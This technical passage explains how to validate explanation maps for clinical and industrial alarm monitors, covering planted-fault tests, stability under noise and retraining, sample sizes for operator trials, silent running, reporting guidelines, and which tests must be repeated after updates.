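Engineers can alter recorded data so that they know what set off an alarm. For example, they could take an uneventful window in which the monitor outputs 0.10 and lower ten minutes of cuff-pressure readings, as if the cuff had slipped. If the output rises to 0.60 and passes the threshold, the altered readings caused the false alarm, because nothing else changed, and the map should rank them near the top. The software must keep its usual baseline for this test. If it used the original window as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values would give every unaltered reading a score of zero, and the map would pass even if its usual baseline were badly chosen.

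Testing the map on true alarms requires faults that lead to real failures. A plant can block a filter on a test rig and record what follows. A hospital can't deliberately make a patient deteriorate, so it has to use recorded deteriorations and removal tests with several replacement values. Baer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 16 kinds of replacement. For most datasets, none of them changed the class of more than 60% of recordings. The results of a removal test should therefore include the number of alarms it silenced as well as an average score.

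The team should report the map's accuracy separately for true and false alarms. Suppose the map marks the right signal for 90% of the 49 false alarms in the worked example but only 30% of the 16 true ones. Its average over all 65 alarms would look acceptable at 75%, yet it would mislead operators in most real emergencies. Baer and colleagues found a gap between predicted classes, but true and false alarms share a predicted class, so each site has to check for a gap between them itself.

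Developers can compare attribution methods on artificial data before choosing one. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides free software that adds a known pattern to a background signal, records its position and scores maps against it. One score is the share of total attribution that falls inside the pattern. If the pattern covers 10 of 120 readings, a map that shades every reading equally scores about 0.08. Baer warns that a network may learn an accidental difference between the classes instead of the added pattern. For example, if a pulse is added and the series is then rescaled to an average of zero, every reading outside the pulse shifts down, and the network could use those readings to recognize the class.

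### Noise and retraining

Engineers can test whether the map is stable under noise by adding measurement errors to copies of the same input, as Prenosis did for its sepsis score. They should compare maps only for copies in which the probability stays about the same, since the map should change if the probability does. If pressure ranks first in 60 of 100 copies and temperature in the other 40, the screen should show the two as a group.

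To test whether the map stays stable under retraining, engineers train several copies of the monitor from different random starting points or slightly different records, then compare their maps for the same alarms. They can also vary the modeling choices. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* describes this kind of test for decision rules used with injured children. The researchers checked how each predictor's importance changed with their modeling choices, such as whether to use a coma score as a number or cut it at a threshold. They found that the coma score choice had minimal effect.

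If equally accurate copies of the model give different maps, the data allow several ways to predict the failure, so an engineer shouldn't read any one map as a diagnosis of the pump. In a plant that links the top-ranked signal to a repair procedure, the procedure would also change from one copy to the next.

### How many decisions does an operator trial need?

The trial should compare operators who see the probability alone with operators who see the same probability and the map. Suppose operators correctly reject 50% of false alarms without the map, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 60%. For 80% power and a 5% two-sided test, each group needs

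$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.5(1-0.5)+0.6(1-0.6)\big]}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

independent decisions about false alarms. If three quarters of the alarms are false, that takes about 510 alarms per group.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some operators reject more alarms than others. If each operator judges m false alarms and the correlation between her decisions is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of

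$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$$

for m = 20 and ρ = 0.05. Each group then needs about 750 false-alarm decisions, or 38 operators who each judge about 27 alarms. A small unit may not have 76 operators. If each person judged half of her alarms with the map and half without it, differences between people would largely cancel, and about 37 operators in total would be enough. This assumes that the map helps everyone about equally, and that seeing some maps doesn't change how people judge the alarms without one.

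A map could pass this test simply by making operators reject more alarms of every kind, so the team also has to show that they don't reject more true alarms. Suppose operators act on 90% of true alarms in both groups, and the hospital wants to rule out a fall of more than 5 percentage points. With the same power and a one-sided 2.5% test, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 565$$

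independent decisions about true alarms. Each operator in the trial sees only about seven, so after the correction for correlation this takes about 105 operators per group. With 38, the trial could rule out only a fall of about 8 points. The team could show more true alarms, but operators might then accept alarms more readily than they do at work.

The hospital has to choose the 5-point limit by weighing unnecessary responses against missed true alarms. In the worked example, a 10-point rise in correct rejections would prevent about five unnecessary responses in 1,000 windows, but a 5-point fall in responses to true alarms would mean missing 0.8 of the 16 true alarms. An intensive care unit might find that unacceptable and set a tighter limit, which would require an even larger trial.

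An experiment on cyberattack alerts from drones shows why overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check 20 alerts. One group saw only the system's verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same explanations.

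| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgment when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations raised accuracy, but the system was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. Participants with explanations did little better than that, and they gave up far more of their own correct judgments than participants without them. On a monitor whose alarms are mostly false, deferring to the system this way would make decisions worse. All participants also saw the same six wrong verdicts, and recruiting more people wouldn't show whether the result holds for other errors. A hospital should draw its test alarms from many patients and give different sets to different operators.

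### Silent running and live use

During silent running, the software computes alarms and maps from live data, but no operator sees them. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour late or a map that highlights a sensor under its old name. It also measures the alarm rate before the alarms can change anyone's treatment. To estimate a positive predictive value of about 25% to within 5 percentage points, a site needs about 290 separate alarms. A ward with three a day would collect them in about 14 weeks, roughly the length of P-WIN's 90-day run. A plant with two pump failures a year can measure its false alarms this way, but it has too few failures to measure sensitivity.

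When hospitals start live use, they can follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from Vasey and colleagues for early clinical trials of decision-support systems. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped write it, and it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. For example, the team must name the intended users and describe how the system fits into patients' care. For the larger trial, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, and CONSORT-AI covers the final report, including an analysis of errors.

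These guidelines cover what a team reports, so a team could complete every item and still find that the map makes decisions worse. Their attention to human factors is still useful. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* advises teams to record from the start how clinicians review, override or act on a model's output, rather than waiting until they have established its accuracy.

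A hospital could introduce the map in randomly chosen wards while staff in the others see only the probability. The comparison should run for months, because any benefit or overreliance in the first weeks might disappear. Clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues suggested that explanations matter most for initial trust and less as people gain experience with a tool. Staff should keep counting the true alarms that operators reject, because a rising number is the clearest reason to withdraw the map.

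### What an update invalidates

The evidence from these tests applies to one version of the monitor, one way of computing the map, one display and one site. Changing any of them invalidates part of the evidence.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Colors, labels or layout | Operators' decisions |
| Baseline or attribution method | Faithfulness, stability, operators' decisions |
| Alarm threshold | Accuracy, faithfulness for any added alarms, operators' decisions |
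| Recalibration of the probability | Calibration, operators' decisions |
| Retrained model | All |
| New sensors, patients or maintenance routine | All, even if the software is the same |

Recalibration has a limited effect on the map if it only scales and shifts the log-odds, changing z to az + c with a positive a. It multiplies integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley scores on the log-odds by a, while c cancels because these scores measure differences. The readings keep their ranking, but the map becomes darker or paler on a fixed color scale.

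Retraining can change which sensors a monitor relies on, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old monitor used pressure sensor A and the new one uses a duplicate, sensor B. The two versions raise the same alarms as long as both sensors work, so an accuracy test won't reveal the change. But the maps now highlight B instead of A, and a fault in B, which used to be harmless, can set off a false alarm.

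Repeating a trial with dozens of operators after every update would be impractical. Engineers could instead run each new version on a fixed library of past alarms and planted faults. If its alarms and maps differ from the old version's by no more than the retrained copies' did in the stability test, a period of silent running may be enough. If they differ more, the site should repeat the operator trial and warn staff. Otherwise, a nurse who has learned that a dark cuff row usually means a slipped cuff could apply that rule to a monitor for which it is no longer true.
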